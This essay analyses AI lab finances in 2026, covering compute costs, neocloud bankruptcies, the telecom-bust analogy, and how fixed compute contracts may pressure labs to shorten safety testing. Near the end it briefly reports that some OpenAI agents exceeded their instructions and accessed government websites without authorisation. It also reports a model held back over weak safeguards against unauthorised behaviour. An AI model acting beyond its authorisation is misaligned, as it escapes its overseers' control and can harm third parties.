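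In a software-only singularity, AI progress would keep accelerating without new chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capability to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9 percent, though it has been rising.

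In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of simulations that draw on the range of published evidence, but cautions that this figure isn't a probability. The model leaves out any bottleneck from training or experimental compute, which a lab short of capital would face.

### DeepSeek's cheap models

The Chinese lab DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that made up for limited compute with better methods. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, DeepSeek said that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek noted that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

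The research and experiments behind DeepSeek's V3 probably cost far more than its final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and report similar ratios at Chinese companies. If the same ratio applied to V3, all the compute used to develop it would have cost about $56 million, before salaries and data. This estimate is rough because the ratio describes a company's whole research programme, not a single model.

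A rental price also doesn't show how much capital someone had to invest in the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips for about 57 days. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the chips would cost $61 million to buy, 11 times the rent for the final run. A lab can avoid that expense only if another company has already paid for the chips and is willing to rent them out for a short time.

Even so, $56 million or $61 million is very little for a model that came close to the best of its time. A few weeks later DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. R1 nearly matched OpenAI's o1, which had come out months earlier. Epoch AI finds this less puzzling if efficiency improves severalfold each year, especially if DeepSeek relied on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the original model's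 capability with 3 percent of the training compute. But somebody first has to pay for the stronger model, so distillation is much better for catching up than for advancing the frontier.

Leading labs can also adopt more efficient methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets each developer do more with the same budget. If a method makes everyone three times as efficient, a lab with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times the effective compute. A lab that loses its funding can therefore keep improving but still fall behind a rival that keeps buying chips, unless it finds better methods and keeps them secret.

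### Paying when customers use the model

Inference scaling means using more compute when a model runs to improve its answers, for example by letting it reason longer or attempt a problem several times. Ho and Berg, cited by Epoch AI, estimated that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

Suppose a lab would have to spend an extra $900 million to train its next model with ten times the compute. If longer reasoning brings the same improvement for an extra 10 cents a question, it costs the lab less in total until customers have asked 9 billion questions. The lab can also charge for the longer reasoning, so it pays most of the cost as revenue comes in. And it can use longer reasoning only for questions that need it.

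A lab still needs chips to produce longer answers. If each answer takes ten times the compute, the same cluster can produce only a tenth as many. A lab that rents chips by the hour can match its costs to its sales, but one that has signed a fixed contract pays for the capacity regardless of sales. When chips are scarce, a lab that gives some customers longer answers has to turn others away, which makes sense only if the first group pays enough to make up for the lost sales.

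Inference has been getting cheaper quickly. Tadepalli relies mainly on an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a graduate-level science test falls 3.2-fold a year, after removing the effect of better hardware. At that rate, an answer that takes ten times the usual compute today would take today's usual amount in about two years. The estimate comes from the prices of a small set of open models over a short period, so it may not hold for frontier models.

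A lab can also use inference to reduce the compute it needs for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, and it used experimental compute 1.38 times as efficiently, but total cost rose by 53 percent. The confidence interval is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. Even if the gain is real, it isn't worth the extra cost when each experiment runs on one chip. But if each experiment uses thousands of chips, the extra thinking costs almost nothing by comparison, and a lab short of compute should do a great deal of it.

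### A lab with no new chips

Suppose a lab's compute and algorithmic efficiency have each tripled every year, so its effective compute has grown ninefold a year. Then the lab can't raise more money, and its compute stays flat. The table shows its effective compute in the following years, starting from 1, under different assumptions about what drives efficiency.

| | Compute keeps tripling | Flat compute, efficiency still triples | Flat compute, labour and experiments both matter | Flat compute, only experiments matter |
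|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 9 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| After 2 years | 81 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| After 3 years | 729 | 27 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| Time to reach 9 | 1 year | 2 years | 2.9 years | 7.3 years |

The last column uses the equation for algorithmic progress from Whitfill and colleagues, with λ and β set to 1. If experimental compute is fixed, efficiency then rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same percentage. After t years it is 1 + t·ln 3, and its annual growth rate falls from 200 percent in the last year before the squeeze to 34 percent in the third year after it.

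In the column where labour also matters, labour has the same weight as experiments and keeps tripling each year, so efficiency is 2·3^(t/2) − 1. A lab short of money could hardly triple its labour each year by hiring. It might do so with AI researchers, because a fixed number of chips can run about three times as many of them each year if inference costs keep falling 3.2-fold annually. But that rate could also slow, since it too depends on finding better algorithms.

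The last column is probably too pessimistic about a frozen budget, because the same money buys better chips each year. If price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year and the lab can keep replacing its chips, its compute and eventually its efficiency will each grow at that rate, so its effective compute will grow about 1.8-fold a year.

The assumption that efficiency would keep tripling looks too optimistic. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments, which compared designs and data at a fixed small scale, efficiency improved only 1.57-fold a year. At that pace, a lab with flat compute would have 3.9 times its original effective compute after three years, slightly less than in the last column. But those experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress, and used models far smaller than a frontier lab's.

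These assumptions matter much less in a short squeeze. After six months with no new chips, the lab's effective compute is 1.5 to 1.7 times its original level in all three flat-compute cases, compared with 3 times if its compute had kept tripling. Better algorithms would make up for some of the missing chips whichever assumption is right, and the lab would need a year or more to find out how long that could last.

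## Whether a financial shock slows progress or concentrates it

Better algorithms would ease a compute shortage for every lab, but a financial shock would hurt some labs more than others. Some people expect a crash to slow AI as a whole. Others expect it to ruin the weaker companies and leave the strongest labs with cheap chips and fewer rivals.

A reader commenting on an essay by Todd argued that a crash could slow AI progress just by stopping investment from growing, even if investment didn't fall. The reader's reasoning was that AI progress depends on fast growth in compute and algorithms, which in turn depends on fast growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, which a loss of funding would hardly have held back, because Apple held more than $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it.

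A hiring freeze could matter nearly as much as a loss of chips. With the values Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, halving a lab's compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by 41 percent, or by 59 percent if the lab also stops hiring.

Todd replied that share prices can crash without much change in investment, because the hyperscalers' revenue doesn't rise and fall much with the economy. Past investment has also locked in some growth, so new advances might attract more money before a cut takes effect. The reader hadn't considered this and became less worried that lower investment and weaker AI progress would reinforce each other. But Todd concedes that his point about hyperscalers is weaker now, since they spend far more relative to their revenue and borrow for more of it.

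The argument for consolidation doesn't depend on spending holding up. *Investment Ahead of Revenue* (Goswami, 2026) calls the AI boom a "productive bubble" whose infrastructure will probably outlast the companies that paid for it. By 1897, companies that controlled about a third of American railway mileage had gone through bankruptcy, yet their track carried freight and passengers for another half-century. Jeff Bezos, quoted in *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, thinks a bust could be good for society once the winners emerge.

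### What happens to a failed company's chips

Suppose a neocloud buys 100,000 chips for $30,000 each. It borrows $2.4 billion of the $3 billion at 9 percent and repays the loan over four years at $741 million a year. Electricity, staff and the building cost 40 cents an hour for each chip, or $350 million a year. If the neocloud rents out every chip at $2 an hour, it has $1.4 billion a year left after operating costs and can easily pay its lenders. If a slump halves the rent to $1, it has $526 million left and defaults.

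The chips keep running because whoever controls them makes 60 cents an hour by renting them out instead of switching them off. A new owner that buys them for $1.2 billion needs only $370 million a year for four years to earn 9 percent a year, so it can make money at the same rent that ruined the first owner. The first owner's shareholders lose everything, its lenders lose half their money, and customers get cheap compute.

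But nobody will order more chips of this kind at that rent, because a new one has to bring in $1.46 an hour to cover its running costs and return 9 percent over four years. While the rent is between 40 cents and $1.46, companies will keep using existing chips but have no reason to add more until rents recover or better chips arrive. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the same crash, because the surviving labs get cheap compute immediately but don't get the growth they were counting on for later years.

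Under a $5 billion loan made to xAI in 2025, the lenders may take over xAI's Colossus cluster if the company defaults and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered their money (McNulty, 2026, *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*). Anthropic has since rented the original Colossus without any default, so one lab's cluster can clearly be useful to another.

McNulty doubts that lenders would want to run such a cluster. About 9 percent of data-centre GPUs fail each year, or roughly 50 a day in a cluster of 200,000. Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong results, which can ruin a training run before anyone notices. The staff know which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, and they may leave when the company fails. Lenders also have little price data, since the main index of rents for Nvidia's H100 chip started only in 2024. They may therefore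 prefer to have the old operator keep running the cluster under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company stay in business while it renegotiates its debts.

If the lenders sell, the most likely buyers are companies with strong credit. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects them to pay mainly for sites with working power and grid connections, and to value the chips as ordinary inventory. This is plausible because new grid connections take a long time.

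The leading labs would gain less from a shock than one might expect from the number of companies that fail. Suppose the failed companies own a tenth of the world's AI compute, and a leading lab that uses another tenth acquires half of their chips. Its compute rises by 50 percent, a one-time gain equal to about five months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. If the lab was already renting those chips, it gains no compute, though its rent might fall. A surviving lab can also hire a failed rival's team, as big companies did in 2024, but this doesn't add researchers to the field.

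### The telecom bust

In the late 1990s, telecom companies built fibre-optic networks for internet traffic that they expected to double every three or four months. Traffic doubled about once a year, according to Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash*. Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre grew fivefold and better equipment let each strand carry 100 times as much. Capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

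Network builders spent about $30 billion on 90 million miles of fibre, according to NYU Stern, and most of it lay unused. In June 2001, Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* put the idle share at 95 percent. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* gave the same estimate for new cable in Seattle in January 2002. The annual price of a fast link between Los Angeles and New York fell from $1.8 million in 2000 to $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to Gerena's *Beyond the Turmoil*.

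Hundreds of companies failed, according to PBS's *Boom and Bust*. Global Crossing, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and agreed eight months later to sell its network to Asian investors, Datamation reported. Iridium had spent about $6 billion on communication satellites, and private investors bought it out of bankruptcy for $25 million, according to Caslon. Lenain and Paltridge report in *After the Telecommunications Bubble* that telecom companies in financial difficulty cut their investment sharply.

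Companies that used the networks did much better than those that built them. According to Odlyzko, revenue from telecom services kept rising through the crash. US LEC, a phone company in North Carolina, expanded across 11 states by leasing cheap capacity and moving customers to its own lines once it had enough customers to justify them. Goswami estimates that the market took about a decade to absorb the spare fibre, which made bandwidth cheap for the consumer internet and cloud computing.

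This history supports the slowdown view just as well as the consolidation view it is often cited for. When telecom companies cut construction, internet companies could still grow for years on fibre that was already in the ground. A frontier lab that wants ten times the compute for its next model needs construction to continue. AI also has far less idle capacity to use. By Goswami's figures, less than 1 percent of rentable data-centre space in Northern Virginia, the largest American market, was empty in 2024, though chips that ordinary companies own often sit idle more than half the time.

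Chips also age much faster than fibre. New equipment at each end made old fibre more useful, but no comparable upgrade exists for an old chip. If price-performance improves 1.35-fold a year, a chip left idle for ten years does about a twentieth of the work of a new one bought at the old chip's original price. Even during a boom, H100 rents fell by about 57 percent between late 2023 and October 2025, according to figures that Feeley cites. They recovered somewhat in early 2026. Cheap chips from a bust would therefore help the surviving labs for a few years rather than a decade.

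The buildings and grid connections are more like fibre. They make up a third of the price of the $15 billion cluster described earlier, and a company could put new chips in them when funding returned. This would shorten the recovery, because the slowest part of the work would already be done. Goswami points out that power plants built for a single site are harder to reuse.

### Gartner's forecast for neoclouds

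On October 14, 2026, Gartner (2026) warned that AI companies might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of infrastructure by the end of 2030 if they kept spending at their current pace. A company writes down an asset when it no longer expects to earn back what it paid. Gibson (2026), in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, reports Gartner's prediction that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030.

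Gartner estimates that data-centre owners would have to take in $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover their capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12 percent return, but it expects them to take in at most $3.6 trillion. Hyperscalers could plausibly cover the difference from their other businesses for years, but neoclouds can't. Gartner also expects spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, which is too slow for most providers to recover their costs before better chips replace the ones they own.

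The $4.9 trillion gap probably overstates the problem, because the calculation seems to count revenue only until 2030, and much of the equipment will still be earning money after that. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) puts capital spending at $7.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030, with nearly $2 trillion of it in the last year. Gartner itself thinks owners could reach the 12 percent return by the end of 2032 at the earliest. A neocloud whose loans fall due in 2029 would not survive that delay, though Microsoft would.

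Forecasts of neocloud revenue also differ widely. In June, Gartner (2026) predicted that neoclouds would win 20 percent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion. Synergy Research Group, cited by CIO Dive, had forecast almost $180 billion. If Synergy's forecast is closer, many more neoclouds could survive.

Gartner's 80 percent refers to companies that cease to operate independently, so it would include a neocloud that a hyperscaler buys, even though its chips keep running. Some coverage made the forecast sound worse. *Gartner Predicts 80% Of Neocloud Companies Will Collapse By 2030* (Scott, 2026) reported double-digit falls in the shares of CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN and Hut 8. Elon Musk counts more than 200 neoclouds, and most of them are presumably small, so 160 could disappear while the largest few kept most of the capacity. That would also fit Gartner's June forecast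 of a 20 percent market share.

### Four kinds of shock

Whether a shock slows AI or concentrates it depends largely on who has to stop building.

| Shock | Who stops building first | Compute at the leading labs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit becomes more expensive | Heavily indebted developers with fixed rents | Grows slightly more slowly | A short delay |
| Lenders refuse weak borrowers | Neoclouds and developers without a strong guarantor | Holds up, but grows more slowly if nobody replaces failed suppliers | Consolidation |
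| Hyperscalers' share prices fall | Perhaps the hyperscalers, if shareholders insist | Little change, or a sharp slowdown about two years later | Depends on the hyperscalers |
| Customer demand fails | Almost everyone | Training may gain at first, then growth stops and compute may shrink | Slowdown and consolidation |

**More expensive credit** does the least damage. A developer with a profit margin of one or two percentage points after interest may cancel its next site, but a lab or hyperscaler that expects to double its sales will pay the higher rate. Few companies fail, so the survivors have little to take over.

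**When lenders refuse weak borrowers**, companies with other sources of income gain most. Feeley reports that Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. Musk has a stake in the matter, since SpaceX also rents out chips and had just borrowed $40 billion to buy more. Volta's loan in Norway also suggests that some weak borrowers could still borrow if they paid enough. Still, the squeeze of autumn 2026 most resembled this kind of shock. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Nebius took a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the high-yield bond market to improve.

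The leading labs would keep the clusters already running but could lose some they were counting on. Anthropic expects chips from Nscale, and OpenAI expects data centres from SB Energy. A hyperscaler could take over those sites, as Microsoft did at Abilene. But free cash flow is negative at most hyperscalers, so it might have to drop one of its own projects to do so, and total planned capacity would still fall.

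A fall in hyperscalers' share prices doesn't take any cash out of their accounts, but it makes raising money by selling shares more expensive. It also forces them to pay more in cash to keep staff who are paid partly in shares. The larger risk is pressure from shareholders. After Meta's shares collapsed in 2022, this pressure may have led the company to cut a building plan it could afford. That collapse was more than three times as deep as the Nasdaq's fall in autumn 2026, and AI companies kept borrowing heavily despite the Nasdaq's fall. If the hyperscalers did cut back together, no other group of companies could replace them, and even the strongest labs would have less compute to rent.

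A fall in customer demand is the most serious kind of financial shock because it removes the reason to build as well as the money. Training could benefit at first. If a lab uses 25 percent of its compute for training and 60 percent to serve customers, and customers' use falls by half, it can more than double its training compute by reassigning the freed capacity. But it has also lost revenue, so the gain lasts only as long as its cash. Once it can't renew its leases, its compute shrinks, no matter how far rents have fallen.

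One shock can also lead to another. A North Carolina industry official told Gerena that in telecoms, disappointing demand set off a price war, which reduced profits and then share prices, until investors stopped providing capital. By late 2026 lenders had become wary of AI, but demand for cloud computing was still growing fast. Concentration is therefore more likely in the near term, and a broad slowdown would probably require demand to fall short of expectations or the hyperscalers to become less willing to invest.

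### How many frontier labs would remain

In Goswami's moderate scenario, several mid-tier model developers fail or merge. In the severe one, multiple frontier labs fail and the hyperscalers survive but sharply reduce their AI investment. In a third, two or three labs end up with most of the value. Goswami compares OpenAI and Anthropic to the telecom operators that borrowed heavily and collapsed. Anthropic's positive free cash flow in the third quarter weakens that comparison, but OpenAI still expects to need a lot of outside money. Google and Meta can fund their labs from advertising revenue.

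Fewer labs could mean faster progress at the frontier, because rivals now repeat much of each other's work. If two equal labs merged and combined their chips, their largest training run could use twice as much compute, equal to seven or eight months of growth for labs whose compute triples each year. But the merger would leave fewer independent teams trying different ideas, and competition authorities might block it.

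Competition would not necessarily weaken if there were fewer companies. Gerena notes that telecom carriers coming out of bankruptcy could add to the pressure on prices because they had excess capacity to sell and wanted their customers back. A neocloud that has shed its debt could put similar pressure on competitors that still have debt to repay.

Independent labs would have more to fear from losing their suppliers. Gartner analyst Will Sommer, quoted in *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026), says that AI companies all want to be "the full-stack", owning everything from the infrastructure to the applications, and that they can't all succeed. If neoclouds disappear, a lab such as Anthropic has to rent more from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, which also sell AI products. Because these companies compete with the lab, they may keep the newest chips for themselves when they are scarce.

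Nvidia would lose customers too. In *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose*, The Information asks how many neoclouds the market and Nvidia can support. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so if either bought a neocloud's site, the site might hold fewer Nvidia processors afterward. Nvidia therefore has good reason to keep some neoclouds in business with guarantees and investment, as long as it can afford to.

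Low chip rents would also help newcomers. A new lab with $500 million could rent 100,000 chips for about seven months at $1 an hour each, or half as long at $2. It would have to find good researchers and raise that money in a bad year for funding, and the chips would be out of date within a few years.

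## Fixed obligations and the pressure to release products

Low chip rents after a slump would barely help a lab that had already signed long contracts at the old price. Such a lab has a fixed compute obligation: it must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. If sales fall short, it can't cut its largest bill to match. It needs new revenue, and the quickest way to get it may be to release a model that its researchers would rather keep testing.

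### How a compute contract resembles debt

Suppose a lab has monthly revenue of $6 billion and costs of $5 billion. If all the costs are fixed, a 10 percent fall in revenue cuts its monthly profit by 60 percent, to $400 million. If half the costs shrink in line with sales, its profit falls by only 35 percent. Interest on a loan magnifies the effect of lost sales on profit in the same way, because the borrower owes it regardless of its sales.

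Labs sign fixed contracts because flexible ones are expensive. Citing Anthropic's amended share prospectus, Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company used $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute costs 30 percent more, for example, a long contract is cheaper for any chips the lab expects to need more than 77 percent of the time.

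Compute contracts are less rigid than debt in some ways. A borrower has already received the money it is repaying, whereas a lab gets new capacity for each month's payment and may be able to rent out what it doesn't need. Some contracts can also be ended early. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for SpaceX's Colossus clusters, up to $45 billion by May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. Leaving would therefore commit Anthropic to only about three more months of payments, or $3.75 billion. If a lab goes bankrupt, US law lets it abandon contracts that are still running, though the suppliers can then claim damages alongside its other creditors.

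### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute, according to Rijo. If Anthropic paid this evenly over 20 years, it would owe about $45 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. At an 8 percent discount rate, those payments would be worth about $440 billion today. The actual payments are probably larger in the early years, since cloud contracts rarely run for 20 years.

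Anthropic owes much of this money no matter how little its customers use its models, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments, and that its growth will probably slow.

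OpenAI is privately held, so most of its figures come from leaks. A July presentation included a plan to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That averages $171 billion a year, more than three times OpenAI's current annualised revenue. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts the company's actual commitments, as opposed to its plans, at $750 billion through 2030, but this figure needs better confirmation. Partners finance much of the building, so OpenAI's own cash burn is far smaller, at $45 billion this year and $40 billion next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

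The table also includes figures from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
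| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $856 billion planned for 2026–2030 | $895 billion committed over about 20 years |
| Funds available | $130 billion on its balance sheet | $147 billion in September, including a credit line |

OpenAI's operating loss includes pay in shares, which the $10.9 billion figure in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) probably leaves out. Reports of its 2025 loss also differ in what they include. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) puts it at $38.5 billion, based on audited accounts, while TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts it at $21 billion. The smaller figure is revenue minus spending, so the larger one must include losses from outside the day-to-day business.

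Anthropic had a small operating loss, but would have made an operating profit without a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for notes that had become more valuable, and its free cash flow was positive. In November it raised more than $100 billion by selling shares.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20 percent below internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini relays. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6. The company also has no credit rating, which makes borrowing expensive.

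### The cost of holding back a release

Suppose a lab has $5 billion a month in fixed costs, $4 billion a month in revenue and $12 billion in cash. It loses $1 billion a month, so it will run out of money in a year. It has a new model ready that would add $1 billion a month in revenue. If it releases the model now, it breaks even and keeps its $12 billion. If it spends three more months on testing, it loses $3 billion, a quarter of its cash, before it breaks even.

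Any lab would forgo the same $3 billion of revenue by waiting, but fixed costs limit how it can respond. If a fifth of this lab's costs were flexible, it could give up $1 billion of compute a month and wait without drawing on its cash, provided it could still serve its customers. Because all its costs are fixed, it has to spend cash or raise more, and investors may refuse just when it needs them. A lab with only $4 billion in cash would use three-quarters of it in the same three months.

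Waiting may still be the better business decision. If an accident would cost the lab $50 billion, three months of testing is worth the money if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than six percentage points. But the lab's owners can't lose more than the lab is worth. If it is worth $20 billion, testing has to lower the chance by more than 15 points for them to gain from waiting. The calculation leaves out any harm to outsiders that the lab doesn't have to pay for.

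Unlike holding back a finished model, pausing training frees chips to serve customers. The lab still has to pay for the chips, but when demand exceeds supply, those customers may cover much of the bill. Demand limits how much of the bill this can cover. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so a full pause would have freed far more capacity than its customers were using.

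Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is as short of cash as the lab in the example. A delay that cost OpenAI $3 billion would use about 2 percent of what it has on its balance sheet, assuming it can spend all of that. The share would be smaller for Anthropic. If their obligations already influence releases, it is probably because managers or investors are looking ahead to bills due in 2028 or later.

### What theory predicts

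*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) described the incentive that led the indebted developer in the earlier example to gamble with its lender's money. The same incentive can lead a lab to release a model before testing it carefully. Suppose a lab owes its suppliers and lenders $20 billion. If it tests the model carefully, the company will be worth $18 billion. If it releases the model now, there is an even chance that the company will be worth $26 billion or, after an accident, $6 billion. The average is $16 billion, so testing is better for the owners and creditors combined. But the creditors would take all $18 billion after testing, while an immediate release gives the owners an even chance of $6 billion. If the lab owed only $8 billion, the owners would expect $10 billion from testing and $9 billion from releasing early, so they would test first.

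*Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (Myers, 1977) describes a problem that can work in the opposite direction. If a lab owes $20 billion and is worth $18 billion, its shareholders would refuse to put in another $1 billion for safety work that would raise its value to $20.5 billion. The first $2 billion of the gain would go to creditors, so the shareholders would get back only $500 million of their $1 billion. They would turn down a promising new model for the same reason. Heavy obligations can therefore slow a lab's research as well as make it neglect safety.

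*Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality* (Maksimovic and Titman, 1991) examines quality that customers can't judge before they buy. Suppose a lab can save $100 million now by cutting tests that customers never see, but will lose $300 million of business in two years when customers discover the faults. At a 10 percent discount rate, the future loss is worth $248 million today, so a financially secure company keeps testing. If there is a 70 percent chance that creditors will own the company by then, the expected cost to today's shareholders is only $74 million, and they gain by cutting the tests. Customers who understand this may avoid heavily indebted suppliers or pay them less.

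All three effects are strongest when failure is a real possibility. They are weak for a lab with years of cash, but would become stronger if its revenue stopped growing while its committed payments kept rising.

### Evidence from other industries

Airlines are a useful comparison because passengers can't inspect an aircraft's maintenance. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the finances and safety records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially the smaller ones. *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (Golbe, 1986) had found no clear link. Crashes are so rare that a study can easily miss a real effect, and bad management might cause both low profits and poor safety.

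Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that US airlines lost more bags and had more late flights when they were in financial distress. They also cut fares, apparently to raise cash quickly. Service improved again once they were in bankruptcy. That fits the idea that the pressure comes from having to keep up payments, since bankruptcy lets a company suspend many of them.

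The pattern appears outside aviation too. *Running on Empty?* (Matsa 2011) found that supermarkets ran out of goods more often after taking on a lot of debt, using the records of government price collectors, who note when an item is missing from the shelf. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw 2016) found that injury rates at American companies rose with debt and after unexpected losses of cash, and fell after unexpected gains. The unexpected changes in cash make this stronger evidence than a simple comparison of rich and poor companies, because bad management is less likely to explain both the change in cash and the change in injuries.

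Drug development is closer to AI, since a company has to decide whether a product is good enough for the next stage. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered human trials between 1990 and 2002. Young companies without a successful product were more likely than established ones to move a drug from the first phase of trials to the second, but their drugs then did worse. The gap was larger among young companies with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers were reluctant to give up on their only product, and cash allowed them to continue. More cash would not necessarily make an AI lab more careful if its managers badly wanted to release a model.

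These studies mostly measure small, frequent failures, and none covers a product that could cause a catastrophe. They still make it plausible that a lab short of cash would cut back on work customers don't notice.

### How the labs have behaved

OpenAI has become more interested in immediate revenue. It put advertisements into ChatGPT in February 2026, after Sam Altman called them a "last resort", as Landymore recounts. 虎嗅网 reports that annual advertising revenue recently rose from $2 billion to $3 billion, about 6 percent of the total. In December OpenAI was reportedly telling staff to focus on short-term revenue instead of gaining users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

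The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits OpenAI's third-quarter recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents, which carry out tasks for customers. The price cuts resemble those of the struggling airlines, though companies also cut prices when business is good. Agents raise a more direct safety question because they can do damage without a person approving each step. In September, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

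Labs have also spent less time on testing. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that testers had six months with GPT-4 but sometimes only days with later models. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient, which may be partly true.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if safety required it. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company takes the same position in its prospectus, where it says it will accept outside evaluators but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

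The best counter-example also comes from OpenAI, which held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, 2026. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was not satisfied with the safeguards against unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models, as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI made both decisions in a quarter when it lost over $10 billion. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

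That shows that large losses and a huge compute bill don't rule out a delay. But this delay was easier because OpenAI's revenue had just grown by nearly 50 percent in a quarter, other AI leaders were calling for a slowdown, and executives were due at the White House the next day. A similar decision now, with flat revenue and an unfinished funding round, would be much stronger evidence.

### Debt, rivalry or a share offering

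Fixed obligations are only one possible reason for these choices. Labs also want to beat their rivals, and OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to impress investors before going public. The three explanations differ on which labs should hurry most.

| Cause | Who should hurry most | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obligations | Labs with large bills and little cash | OpenAI's turn to advertising and short-term revenue | OpenAI shortened testing before it signed most of its contracts |
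| Rivalry | Every lab in a close race, however rich | Anthropic's unwillingness to slow down alone | OpenAI held back a model that rivals could have overtaken |
| A share offering | Labs about to sell shares | OpenAI's new focus on revenue before listing in 2027 | OpenAI postponed its listing, citing safety |

Google is the most useful comparison because it can fund its AI work from advertising revenue. TechCrunch's 2025 article *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing the usual safety documentation, though a late report doesn't prove that the testing was poor. Google was in a hurry despite having plenty of cash, which suggests that rivalry also creates pressure to release products.

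Rivalry also looks like the better explanation for the weaker pause commitments. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February, before it had disclosed most of its compute commitments. Some months later, InterCapital still counted only about $145 billion in Anthropic's three main disclosed agreements. Anthropic may already have been negotiating the rest, so the timing doesn't rule out those commitments as a cause.

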